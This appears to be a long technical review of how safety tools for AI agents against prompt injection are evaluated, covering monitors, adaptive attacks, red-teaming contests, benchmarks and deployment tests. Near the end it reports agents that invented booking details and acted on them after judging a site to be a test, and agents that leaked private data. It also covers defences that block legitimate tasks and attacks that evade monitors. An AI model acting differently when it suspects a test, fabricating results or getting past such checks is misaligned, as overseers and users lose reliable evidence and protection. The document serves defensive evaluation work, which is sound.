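Base rates also affect the F1 score, which many papers use to rank monitors. On the benchmark ASSE-Security, DreamGuard detected 77.2% of unsafe runs with 9.8% false positives, for an F1 of 82.9. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, the same two rates would give an F1 below 2. Even on the benchmark, an unusable monitor can get a fairly high F1. One version of DreamGuard, trained without the first stage, raised false alarms on 92% of safe runs but still had an F1 of 70.3 because it detected every unsafe run.

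A low share of real alarms doesn't always mean that blocking is a mistake. Hermon and colleagues derive a rule for when to remove a suspicious passage, and it applies equally to blocking an action. Let r be the probability that the action is an attack, H the cost of letting an attack through, and L the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Blocking costs (1 − r) × L on average and allowing costs r × H, so blocking is better when

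r > L ÷ (L + H)

In the example, an alarm has a 4.5% chance of being real. Blocking every flagged call is therefore worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 21 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A ratio that high is plausible for payments but not for looking up train times.

Long tasks suffer most from false positives. An independent 2% chance of a wrongful block per call would stop nearly 8% of four-call tasks, but with 20 legitimate calls the chance of at least one wrongful block is

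1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

or about one task in three. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a monitor that dislikes one unusual payee may flag every payment to it. If all the errors fell on the same few tasks, only 2% of tasks would suffer, and if no task had more than one, 40% would. Evaluators should therefore count affected tasks directly.

### Delay and computing cost

The delay from safety checks also adds up over a task. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 0.025 seconds per check for DreamGuard, 6.3 seconds for GuardAgent and 10.6 seconds for SafePred. Over 20 checks, DreamGuard would add half a second, GuardAgent about two minutes and SafePred about three and a half minutes. GuardAgent and SafePred use a language model to reason about each action, while DreamGuard uses a small network to update a summary of the run.

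Measurements from different papers are much harder to compare. Shahriar and colleagues list delays from 0.06 milliseconds for a simple prompt defence to about 30 minutes for a system that investigates past attacks. They warn readers not to rank systems that do different jobs on different hardware.

A tool can also appear to use few resources because it ends tasks early. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) measured attack success rate, benign utility, time and token use on one benchmark. Defences that supervise the agent's actions increased computation up to threefold, but with one of them, Progent, runs took less than 80% of the normal time. A likely reason is that Progent blocked some tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey and test of defences against jailbreaking, found that very restrictive defences appeared to use few resources partly because they ended benign requests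 without completing them.

Dividing total cost by the number of completed tasks accounts for the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an unprotected agent costs 10 cents per attempt and completes 80% of tasks, while a protected one costs 6 cents per attempt and completes 40%. The protected agent is cheaper per attempt but costs 15 cents per completed task, compared with 12.5 cents for the unprotected agent.

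### Ways of combining the measures

A weighted score is the most common way to turn several measures into one. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains agents on failed runs, adds utility under attack to 100 minus the ASR. On AgentDojo's banking cases, its own model scored 130.6 and a rival, Meta-SecAlign, scored 123.6. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | User tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
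|---|---|---|
| SR-Agent, the paper's own | 52 of 144 | 8 of 144 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 36 of 144 | 2 of 144 |

SR-Agent completed 16 more tasks than Meta-SecAlign but let through six more attacks. The score counts a successful attack as no worse than an unfinished task. If a successful attack counts more than 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7, times as much, Meta-SecAlign ranks first. Banking may justify such a weight, since most customers would probably rather leave three bills unpaid than have their savings stolen.

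Shaw uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of benign utility and 100 minus the ASR. A tool that blocks everything scores 50, so the measure penalises inaction. The agent on GPT-5.6 Terra scored 95.0 without a safety tool and 93.1 with the LLM judge, which correctly shows that the judge made things worse on this test.

The weights in an overall score can be hard to recognise. The overall score in *SoK* gives equal weight to security, utility and efficiency. Its security component averages three measures, including the share of attacks stopped and the share of benign requests accepted. The share of attacks stopped therefore has a direct weight of only one ninth, and helpfulness counts under both security and utility.

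An evaluator can avoid weights by setting a fixed limit on the false positive rate and picking the tool with the highest detection rate among those that meet it. In Lin and colleagues' results on ASSE-Security, the choice is Llama Guard 4 (43% detection) with a 5% limit, DreamGuard (77%) with a 10% limit, and PolicyGuard (85%) with a 35% limit. A small change in the limit can change the choice. DreamGuard's false positive rate was 9.8%, so with a 9.5% limit the choice would again be Llama Guard 4. A fairer version sets each tool's threshold to meet the limit before comparing detection rates.

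A minimum utility works similarly but also covers harm from causes other than wrongful blocks. The results of Zheng and colleagues on AgentDojo show how much the choice of rule matters. The candidates are their monitor with standard training (an ASR of 0.9% and a benign utility of 85.3%), the version with balanced training (1.2% and 90.7%) and Qwen3-4B (12.3% and 93.0%). None of the three dominates another, and each wins under some rule:

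| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Security and utility count equally | Balanced training |
| Security counts 20 times as much as utility | Standard training |
| Utility counts 5 times as much as security | Qwen3-4B |
| ASR of at most 1%, then highest utility | Standard training |
| Utility of at least 92%, then lowest ASR | Qwen3-4B |

The weights should also reflect how common attacks are. Adding the two percentages with equal weight assumes that attacks are as common as benign tasks. Suppose instead that one task in 1,000 contains an attack and that the rates from AgentDojo hold. In 100,000 tasks, replacing Qwen3-4B with the balanced monitor would prevent about 11 successful attacks and cause about 2,300 more benign tasks to fail. The balanced monitor would be better only if a successful attack did more harm than about 207 failed tasks. Standard training would be better than balanced training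 only if a successful attack did more harm than about 18,000 failed tasks.

The remaining option is to report each measure separately. This keeps the information users need to weigh the measures according to their own priorities, but it identifies a best tool only when one matches or beats all the others on every measure.

### Grading attacks by severity

ASR gives a harmless note and a stolen database the same weight. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, instead grades each run by the worst thing the agent did for the attacker:

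| Level | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect |
| 1 | A control blocked the harmful action |
| 2 | Reversible action that affected only the user |
| 3 | Irreversible action that affected only the user |
| 4 | Effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Somebody gained new access or powers |
| 6 | Several completed actions of increasing severity |

A program assigns the level from the record of tool calls, the properties of each software tool and the attacker's stated goal. It doesn't use the benchmark's own verdict.

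On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, marking untrusted text with delimiters lowered the ASR of an agent on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%. The number of runs at level 5 or 6 rose from one to three out of 50, a change well within chance (p is about 0.6 by Fisher's exact test). Owiredu-Ashley nevertheless concludes that the attacks that still succeeded became more dangerous.

Severity scores also depend on the weight given to each level. In these counts, the average level falls from 2.76 to 2.50 with the delimiters, but total harm rises by 80% if each level from 3 upwards counts ten times as much as the one below. The levels rank outcomes by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than the next, so evaluators should report the number of runs at each level instead of an average.

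Severity grading can also uncover harm that the benchmark missed. In another test, a filter that withheld risky software tools cut the ASR from 40% to 0% over 55 runs. In one of those runs, the agent had still sent a calendar invitation to the attacker's address, but the benchmark checked only for an email. This finding is sounder than the delimiter finding because a single verified leak disproves the claim that nothing got through.

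The scale grades actions by type, regardless of their size. Sharing a lunch menu with an outsider is level 5, while emailing that person a customer database is level 4. A company would have to account for the value of the data or money at stake separately.

Three LLM judges could apply the scale fairly well from a plain description of each run. They gave exactly the same grade as the program on 86% to 97% of 188 runs, although half of these runs were harmless and therefore easier to grade. All three judges graded every level 6 run as level 4. There were only three such runs, but missed cases matter most at this level.

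### Whether users need a single score

A buyer has to pick one tool, and one without a security team may not know how to weigh an ASR against a false positive rate and a delay. If the evaluator doesn't combine the measures, the buyer will do so informally, perhaps by looking only at the ASR. Publishing a formula for combining them before the test also prevents developers from advertising whichever measure favours their tool.

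Hermon and colleagues argue against a single security score because the best balance between security and usefulness depends on how much harm each kind of error does to a particular user. Missing text harms a translation service more than a hijack does, while the reverse is true for a payment agent. In their model, no fixed rule for handling ambiguous text is best for every combination of these harms. A better language model doesn't solve this problem, since it can't determine how much an error would harm a particular company. A single score also allows high usefulness to offset a disastrous attack, which a bank would never accept.

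The case against a single score is strongest when the score is meant for all users. A score for a specific use, such as paying household bills, can be very helpful if the evaluator states how often it assumes attacks occur and how serious it considers each error. The evaluator should also publish the underlying counts, so that buyers who weigh the errors differently can recalculate the score. If the ranking stays the same under any plausible change in those assumptions, the buyer can rely on the score. If the ranking reverses when a successful attack counts three times as much as an unfinished task, as it does for SR-Agent and Meta-SecAlign, the buyer has to decide how much worse an attack would be.

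## Tests in which the attacker responds to the safety tool

Most published ASRs come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the safety tool. A low ASR on such a test is evidence that the tool stops those attacks, and perhaps close variants. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker noticed that an attack had failed and tried a different one. In an adaptive test, the attacker may learn about the tool and revise the attack.

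Attack success rates can be much higher when the attacker adapts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Why a static test covers only known attacks

Researchers learned this earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". In their example, a system fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

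*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the developer then changes the defence, the old result no longer counts and evaluators have to attack the new version. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises researchers for usually testing language model defences with generic attacks from earlier work, without adapting them.

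Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran ten safety tools through both kinds of test. Their static attack is one supplied with AgentDojo. In the adaptive test, a language model writes an attack, learns how many times it succeeded, and tries again, for six rounds. These are the ASRs of four tools protecting an agent on GPT-4o mini:

| Safety tool | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
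| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard, a filter that detects injected instructions, was the best of the four in the static test and the second worst in the adaptive one. The ASR against it rose less on newer agents, from 0% to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 8.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any tool, so the static test could show almost no benefit from using one.

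### What an adaptive test must declare

An "adaptive" attack can be anything from an afternoon of trial and error to months of professional work, so a result means little unless the evaluator reports what resources the attacker had.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, because developers can't expect to keep a design secret. A defence may still depend on a small secret, such as a key, if the developer can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) separate the attacker's access to the model from the attacker's knowledge of the task. Their best-informed attacker knows exactly what the user will ask, while others must write one attack that works for many requests. The attacker in AutoDojo knows neither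 the user's request nor which safety tool is running.

An attacker's access includes the feedback it receives. When Ma and colleagues told the attacker which user tasks each attack had succeeded on, instead of only the total, PIGuard's ASR on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. When they also revealed why attacks had failed, including PIGuard's internal scores, its overall ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. An attacker can ignore extra information, so the fall reflects a poor search, not a safer tool. Apart from chance, an adaptive ASR is the minimum an attacker could achieve, because somebody with the same resources might do better.

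Evaluators can raise that minimum by combining attacks. Ma and colleagues counted only newly written attacks, even where an existing one worked better, so a few adaptive ASRs are lower than the static ones. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends taking the best attack on each case:

ASR(best per case) = cases in which at least one attack succeeded ÷ all cases

If two attacks each succeed in 30% of cases, with no overlap, this ASR is 60%. Testers have to run the same number of attacks against the unprotected agent, for the reasons given earlier about repeated attempts.

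The budget should cover queries to the protected agent, computing costs and hours of human work. Attackers with equal budgets still differ greatly in skill. The best of four earlier automated attacks had an ASR of 5.7% against DataFilter, compared with 33.4% for AutoDojo. An evaluator who tried only the earlier four would have overestimated DataFilter's security. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger language models write more effective attacks, but safety-trained ones sometimes refuse to write any. Evaluators should therefore name the attacker model and report its refusals, which could otherwise be mistaken for successful defences.

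Who carries out the attack also matters, because developers know their tool best but have little incentive to defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 image-classifier defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests.

Evaluators should fix a stopping rule in advance, such as a set number of queries. A developer who stops after the first few attacks fail will nearly always report a low attack success rate (ASR).

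### Attack success as a function of effort

A curve of ASR against attacker effort is more informative than one number. With PIGuard defending the GPT-4o mini agent, ASR was 26.0% after two rounds of AutoDojo, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. The curve had levelled off by round six for banking and Slack tasks, but most of the successes on travel tasks came later. A flat curve may only reflect the limits of the attacker used in the test, and a different attacker might still succeed more often.

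Human effort is harder to measure. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant protected by known safety tools. The organisers argue that ASR confuses a tool's difficulty with the effort teams put in, since teams often practised on one configuration and then reused what worked. They instead report the share of teams that eventually succeeded, along with the number of submissions before each successful team's first success:

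| Detector | Teams that succeeded (one scenario, GPT-4o mini) | Average submissions before first success (all scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |

The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed, probably most of all for the LLM judge. Survival analysis, a method from medicine, can include those teams by counting a team that gave up after 300 submissions as having needed more than 300. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses this method to plot how the chance of a successful attack grows with the attacker's budget.

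Suppose that four of ten teams succeed within 100 submissions, three give up at 100, and one of the remaining three succeeds at 200. The simple success rate is 50%. Survival analysis gives 1 − (6/10 × 2/3) = 60%, because only three teams were still trying after 100. This assumes that the teams that gave up would have done as well as those that continued, which may overstate the chances of discouraged teams.

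Failure to break a tool is weak evidence unless the effort is known. Let w be the probability, before the test, that the tool is weak, and q the chance that these attackers would break a weak tool. If they could never break a strong one, then after they fail

P(weak) = w(1 − q) ÷ [w(1 − q) + 1 − w]

If the probability that a tool is weak (w) is 50% before a test, a failed attack lowers it to 44% when the attackers had a 20% chance of breaking a weak tool (q), and to 5% when they had a 95% chance. Evaluators can roughly estimate q by giving the same attackers the same budget against tools already known to be weak.

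### Red-teaming competitions as evidence

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming competition, in which people compete to make a system fail. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 simulated scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. They saw the agents' responses immediately, but not the names of the models. Automated judges scored the attacks, and human experts reviewed appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every agent.

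Such a contest draws on the ideas of many people with different skills, which a small research team can't match. One verified success is enough to prove that successful attacks exist, but the success rate is much harder to interpret. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%, yet the paper reports an overall attack success rate of 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Neither figure is the chance that a real attack would succeed, because participants could practise freely and choose their targets.

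Prize rules also affect which attacks a contest collects. Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, ranked participants by how many different targets they broke and then by speed. The top five each broke 924, which was probably the maximum. This ranking gave participants no reason to look for a more harmful attack on a target they had already broken. One model was added late, when participants already had practice, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

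A contest misses attackers who can spend more than the prizes justify, or who would rather keep a valuable attack secret. It can also give participants unrealistic advantages. The 464 participants in a follow-up contest could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* therefore calls its results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This claim is too strong, because more skilled participants might have succeeded more often. Successes also kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

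Neither contest added external safety tools to the agents, so their results provide little evidence about filters or monitors. LLMail-Inject did test such tools, and Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened them for a second phase. In that phase, no submission beat the GPT-4o mini assistant protected by all the tools combined. The researchers changed several tools and instructions at once, so they can't tell which change helped.

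Evaluators can replay attacks from a contest against new systems. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had an ASR below 5% on earlier benchmarks but 32% on attacks from LLMail-Inject. However, a replay is a static test, and its attacks will become outdated. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations have to keep changing for this reason. Gray Swan's follow-up contest now recurs and had run five more rounds in 2026 by August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

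### Tailored attacks and comparable scores

The best test of a tool uses attacks tailored to it, but the ASRs of tools that face different attacks aren't comparable. If one tool's ASR is 10% and another's is 30%, the second may have faced a better attacker. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied.

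*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that searches for a suitable attack on each image-classifier defence. The attacks it found did at least about as well as the standard set on all 24 defences tested, and clearly better on 10. *RobustBench* (2020), from the same field, compromises by testing every defence against the standard set and letting outsiders submit results from tailored attacks, especially where the standard score looks too good.

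AutoDojo standardises the attacker's procedure and budget but lets the attacks differ. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is another common platform for comparing defences under varied attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues also intended AgentDojo to support adaptive attacks, but many developers run only the fixed attacks supplied with it.

An attack given the same budget against every tool may still test some tools less severely than others. AutoDojo was the strongest of the five automated attacks against most tools, but not against DRIFT, so a comparison based on AutoDojo may make DRIFT look better than it is. Developers could also tune their tools to resist AutoDojo's search method. Ma and colleagues respond that the search can be rerun on the new version, but this helps only if the search can find the remaining weaknesses.

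In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that progress can be measured while human experts find attacks that automated methods miss and companies change their models without notice. Developers can partly address this by reporting both a standardised adaptive attack success rate (ASR), for comparison with rivals, and the highest ASR that any tailored attack achieved, with the model version and date.

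### Guarantees by design

The permission and data-flow systems introduced earlier can offer a guarantee by design, which is a limit on the agent's actions that holds whatever the model outputs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has converged on enforcing security outside the model instead of training it to refuse malicious instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, such a system for coding agents. The program around the model holds a set of permissions and executes a call only if one of them covers it. The model may still follow an injected instruction, but the resulting call fails if the agent lacks permission. In the electricity bill example, permission to pay only the utility company's account would block the 900-euro transfer even if the email led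 the model to attempt it.

An evaluator then has to check the assumptions behind the guarantee instead of anticipating every attack. CapScope's guarantee requires that every external action pass through the checking program, that the checks implement the permissions correctly, and that only the trusted program can grant new ones. Engineers can review and test these properties as they would those of other software. Even if all three hold, an agent may misuse a permission it legitimately has. For example, an agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy private data from the first to the second.

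Nasr and colleagues didn't test any systems that track where the values in each tool call came from, so their finding doesn't extend to such systems. The evidence for these systems is promising. Ma and colleagues conclude that two of them, CaMeL and ROPE, resist reworded attacks as long as their policies are correct. But four of the six researchers behind AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

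Correct policies are hard to write, and strict ones prevent useful work. CaMeL reduced benign utility more than any other tool on four of the five agent models. Progent, which restricts tool calls with rules based on the user's request, lowered benign utility by at most 7 points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the two tested models' benign utility from 46.7% and 36.7% to below 7%. Vague requests make the problem worse. If a user says "pay my bills" and a new supplier's account number appears only in an email, the system must either trust the email or block a genuine payment.

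### How strong an attacker a product should withstand

Developers of ordinary products can object that an attacker with unlimited time and full knowledge is the wrong standard, since locks are useful even though experts can pick them. Carlini and colleagues accept that a meaningful defence requires limits on the attacker, and say that a critic who exceeds the stated limits hasn't broken the defence. Unrealistic attacks can also give misleading results. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that the standard attacks on image classifiers changed pictures so much that simple detectors caught nearly all the altered pictures.

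Ma and colleagues similarly distinguish between showing that a defence can be broken in principle and measuring how well it withstands a realistic attacker. But their own attacker is far from unlimited and still succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, so the choice between the two standards makes no difference for a filter that fails this often.

The objection is stronger for a tool that only well-funded attackers can break. Raising the average number of attempts from 89 to 506 helps if each attempt costs money or risks discovery. However, attackers can often reuse a successful attack. In the follow-up contest, one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attack that costs 5,000 euros to develop and earns 50 euros per victim makes a profit after the first hundred victims. A developer should therefore base the test budget on what an attacker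 could gain from all the product's users together, and publish the curve beyond that budget for buyers who have more to lose.

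## Realistic environments and evidence from deployment

A low attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark is useful to a buyer only if it predicts how the safety tool will perform with the buyer's own agent, tasks and attackers. Researchers can partly check this by comparing benchmarks and by making simulated environments more realistic.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

In May 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared how four benchmarks rank twelve models. Two of the benchmarks were AgentDojo (250 attack cases per model) and InjecAgent (50). The others were AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests from users, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. The paper tested models without safety tools, so it can't show whether the benchmarks would rank tools similarly.

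The paper measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For m benchmarks and n models without ties,

W = 12S ÷ [m²(n³ − n)]

where S adds up the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. The paper reports W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concludes that the choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion about safety. The strongest correlation between two benchmarks was negative, at −0.53 for AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

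However, the AgentDojo scores are probably upside down. They give Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 an ASR of 100%, although neither model followed any of the InjecAgent attacks. Li and colleagues tested four of the same models in AgentCanary with an attack template from AgentDojo, and their results are much closer to the reversed scores:

| Model | AgentDojo ASR as published | Reversed | Unsafe outcomes in AgentCanary |
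|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 76% | 24% | 27% |

The paper calculated attack success rate (ASR) as 1 minus a "security" score. If that score was already the share of successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the AgentDojo ranking, and the error would change the paper's main conclusion. Calculated from the published table with a correction for ties, agreement between the benchmarks (W) is 0.19 with the scores as printed (p = 0.67) and 0.56 with the AgentDojo scores reversed (p = 0.01). Among the 11 models with complete results, Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe on every benchmark, and it accounts for much of the agreement. Without it, the agreement is no longer significant.

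Even correct scores would not show whether two benchmarks for the same risk agree. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test indirect prompt injection, and ten of those 11 models had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so it can't rank those ten. The rankings in AgentDojo's four main environments did agree well, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, and reversing all the scores would not change these correlations.

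### AgentDyn and open-ended tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether safety tools remain usable on open-ended tasks. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require an agent to change the plan it made from the user's request, whereas all 60 tasks in AgentDyn do. For example, a shop may email a one-time password during a purchase, and the agent has to use it although the user never mentioned it. A safety tool that treats every outside instruction as an attack will stop the purchase. AgentDyn's tasks also take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

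The benchmark has 560 attack cases across shopping, software development and daily life. Its attackers can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertisement on a web page. In one AgentDojo environment, by contrast, the injection is in the main text of a person's own website.

The table compares results for agents built on GPT-4o. The AgentDojo figures come from the main table in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' paper, which took some of them from other papers, so small differences mean little.

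| Safety tool | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Benign utility, AgentDyn | ASR, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeated user request | 85.5% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Special marks | 71.7% | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AgentDojo predicted the order of the four safety tools fairly well, but not how much they would reduce utility. The tool filter reduced benign utility by 10 points on AgentDojo and by 45 on AgentDyn, because it withheld software tools that the agent later needed. CaMeL, which fixes its program before the agent reads anything untrusted, completed no AgentDyn task with any model, so its ASR of zero there is not evidence of security. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each environment, so careful policy writing might improve its result.

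Detectors also performed poorly. The GPT-4o agent completed none of the 60 tasks with ProtectAI and six with PIGuard. With PromptGuard 2, it completed 60% of tasks without an attack but only 21% under attack, because PromptGuard 2 discards the whole tool result when it finds an injection. DRIFT did best among the tools that brought the ASR below 5%, with a benign utility of 30% and an ASR of 0.8%. Three of the six AgentDyn researchers helped build DRIFT, though the same three also helped build PIGuard, which did badly.

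AgentDyn instructs agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because they often stopped to ask. This makes the test less realistic. In ordinary use, asking about an unexpected payment may be the right response, so a safety tool that relies on user confirmation would look worse in this test than it is.

Neither benchmark's mix of tasks is likely to match a real agent's work. If half of a company's tasks resemble AgentDojo's and half resemble AgentDyn's, expected benign utility with the tool filter is about 41%, the average of 73.1% on AgentDojo and 8.3% on AgentDyn. A buyer could estimate the proportions from records of the agent's past tasks.

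The action monitor by Zheng and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison because they ran the same monitor and agent on both benchmarks. The monitor cut the ASR from about 25% to 1.2% on AgentDojo, but only from about 21% (implied by their reported averages) to 9.3% on AgentDyn. These are relative reductions of about 95% and 56%.

The difference between two versions of this monitor was much more consistent across the two benchmarks. Balanced training raised utility by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, and the ASR by 0.3 points on both. A benchmark may therefore be more reliable for choosing between two similar versions than for estimating how well either will work elsewhere.

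The attacks in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn are weak against newer models. Without a safety tool, the standard attack succeeded 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. For such models, AgentDyn is a better test of how much a safety tool reduces utility than of how much it improves security.

### Safety tools in AgentCanary

AgentCanary, built by a different team from AgentDyn's, runs each agent in its own Linux container with working files, email and web pages. A harmful command changes the container's contents, and the software records the change. Li and colleagues added three open-source safety tools to the agent framework OpenClaw and tested them with five open-weight models. The attacks came through the user's request, outside content, the agent's memory, tampered skills, and sequences of requests over several sessions.

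An LLM judge scored each run. The overall score gives most weight to preventing harm and the rest to recognising the attack and completing the task, where these apply. These are averages over the five models:

| Safety tool | Overall score | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Change in overall score, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 50.0% | 57.8% | – |
| ClawKeeper | 51.0 | 46.4% | 58.4% | +0.3 to +5.6 |
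| SecureClaw | 47.9 | 50.5% | 57.5% | −3.6 to +4.1 |
| Shield | 51.8 | 45.8% | 56.2% | −0.8 to +8.0 |

Even with the best tool, nearly half of the runs ended unsafely. Li and colleagues report little variation between repeated runs, but changes of one or two points could still result from which cases were chosen.

The value of a tool depended heavily on the model. In the 181 cases with injections in outside content, Shield prevented 8 unsafe outcomes with GLM-5 but left 20 more tasks unfinished. With MiniMax-M2.5, it prevented 23 and left only 5 more unfinished. A developer who tested only one of these models would be misled about the other.

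Some comparisons between agents with and without safety tools may use different sets of cases. For attacks through memory, the percentages reported with safety tools are consistent with a total of 104 cases, but those for unprotected GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5 are consistent with only 23 or 46. Shield appeared to cut GLM-5's unsafe outcomes in this category from 43.5% to 30.8%, but part of that drop may come from the difference in cases.

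AgentCanary also shows that a model's score on injections is a poor guide to how it handles other attacks. Across twelve unprotected models, an average of 9% of runs with injections in outside content ended unsafely, compared with 42% for contaminated memory and 62% for tampered skills. GPT-5.4 had no unsafe outcomes with the injection template shown earlier, but 38.5% of its runs with contaminated memory ended unsafely. AgentDojo tests only injections in outside content, so a safety tool's success there is weak evidence that it would stop other kinds of attack.

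### The Singapore and South Korea test

Agents can also leak data when nobody attacks them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint test that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published in June 2026. The test covered 12 routine jobs, such as scheduling a meeting with another company without revealing that the user's own company was considering suing it. Each institute built its own test software and ran three unnamed models ten times on every job, making 720 runs between them. Both used the same scoring criteria and LLM judge.

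The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15% to 58%, depending on the model, the set of jobs and the test software. Agents often completed the job without handling data safely. In Singapore's runs of a customer service job, two models met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe. The simulated customer pressed for supplier details that the agent was not allowed to share, and these requests contained no injected instructions for a filter to detect.

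The two institutes' results agreed more on safety than on correctness. On Singapore's six jobs, Model B was fully safe in all 60 runs with Singapore's software and in 59 of 60 with South Korea's, but it was fully correct in 35 runs with Singapore's and 21 with South Korea's. On South Korea's jobs, Model B had the best safety score with both institutes' software, but Model B met the most correctness criteria with one and Model A with the other.

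When an agent never reached a risky step, such as sending an email, Baek and colleagues left the related criteria out of the safety score and reported how many they excluded. For Model C on South Korea's jobs, the excluded criteria made up 2.5% of safety criteria with Singapore's software and 19.1% with South Korea's. Evaluators of safety tools need the same count, because a tool that stops the agent early also leaves later risks untested.

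### When an agent recognises the simulation

Baek and colleagues tried to hide signs of a simulation by masking local addresses and making dates consistent. They found that explicit recognition of the simulation was rare and occurred only in a flight-booking job. In one run, the agent met a card error, decided that the site was probably a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. In another, the booking site didn't open, so the agent invented reservation details and added the flights to the calendar, reasoning that this was a test environment.

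An agent's score can be biased in either direction if it recognises that it is in a simulation. It may take risks it would otherwise avoid. It may also act more carefully than usual, or skip the step at which it would have handled private data. Suppose an agent recognises the simulation in 20% of runs and never follows an attack in those runs. If its overall ASR is 10%, its ASR in the remaining runs is 12.5%.

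Excluding runs in which the agent says it recognises the simulation doesn't fully remove the bias, because those runs may differ from the others in difficulty. An agent may also recognise a simulation without mentioning it. Comparing agents with and without the safety tool cancels some of the bias, but only if both recognise the simulation equally often. The tool's notices about blocked actions could make those rates differ.

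The simulated user can cause similar problems. In one flight-booking run, the language model playing the user made up a confirmation number after the agent reported that it couldn't verify the booking, and the agent continued with the false information. A fault like this could make a safety tool look responsible for a failure it didn't cause.

### Evidence from agents in use

These tests simulate use, and none includes data on alert volumes, wrongful blocks or incidents from a working product. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* surveyed 40 benchmarks and found that only four ran agents in containers and one in a live environment. It also found that benchmark results had not been validated against records of real incidents, so the relationship between published scores and harm in use has not been measured.

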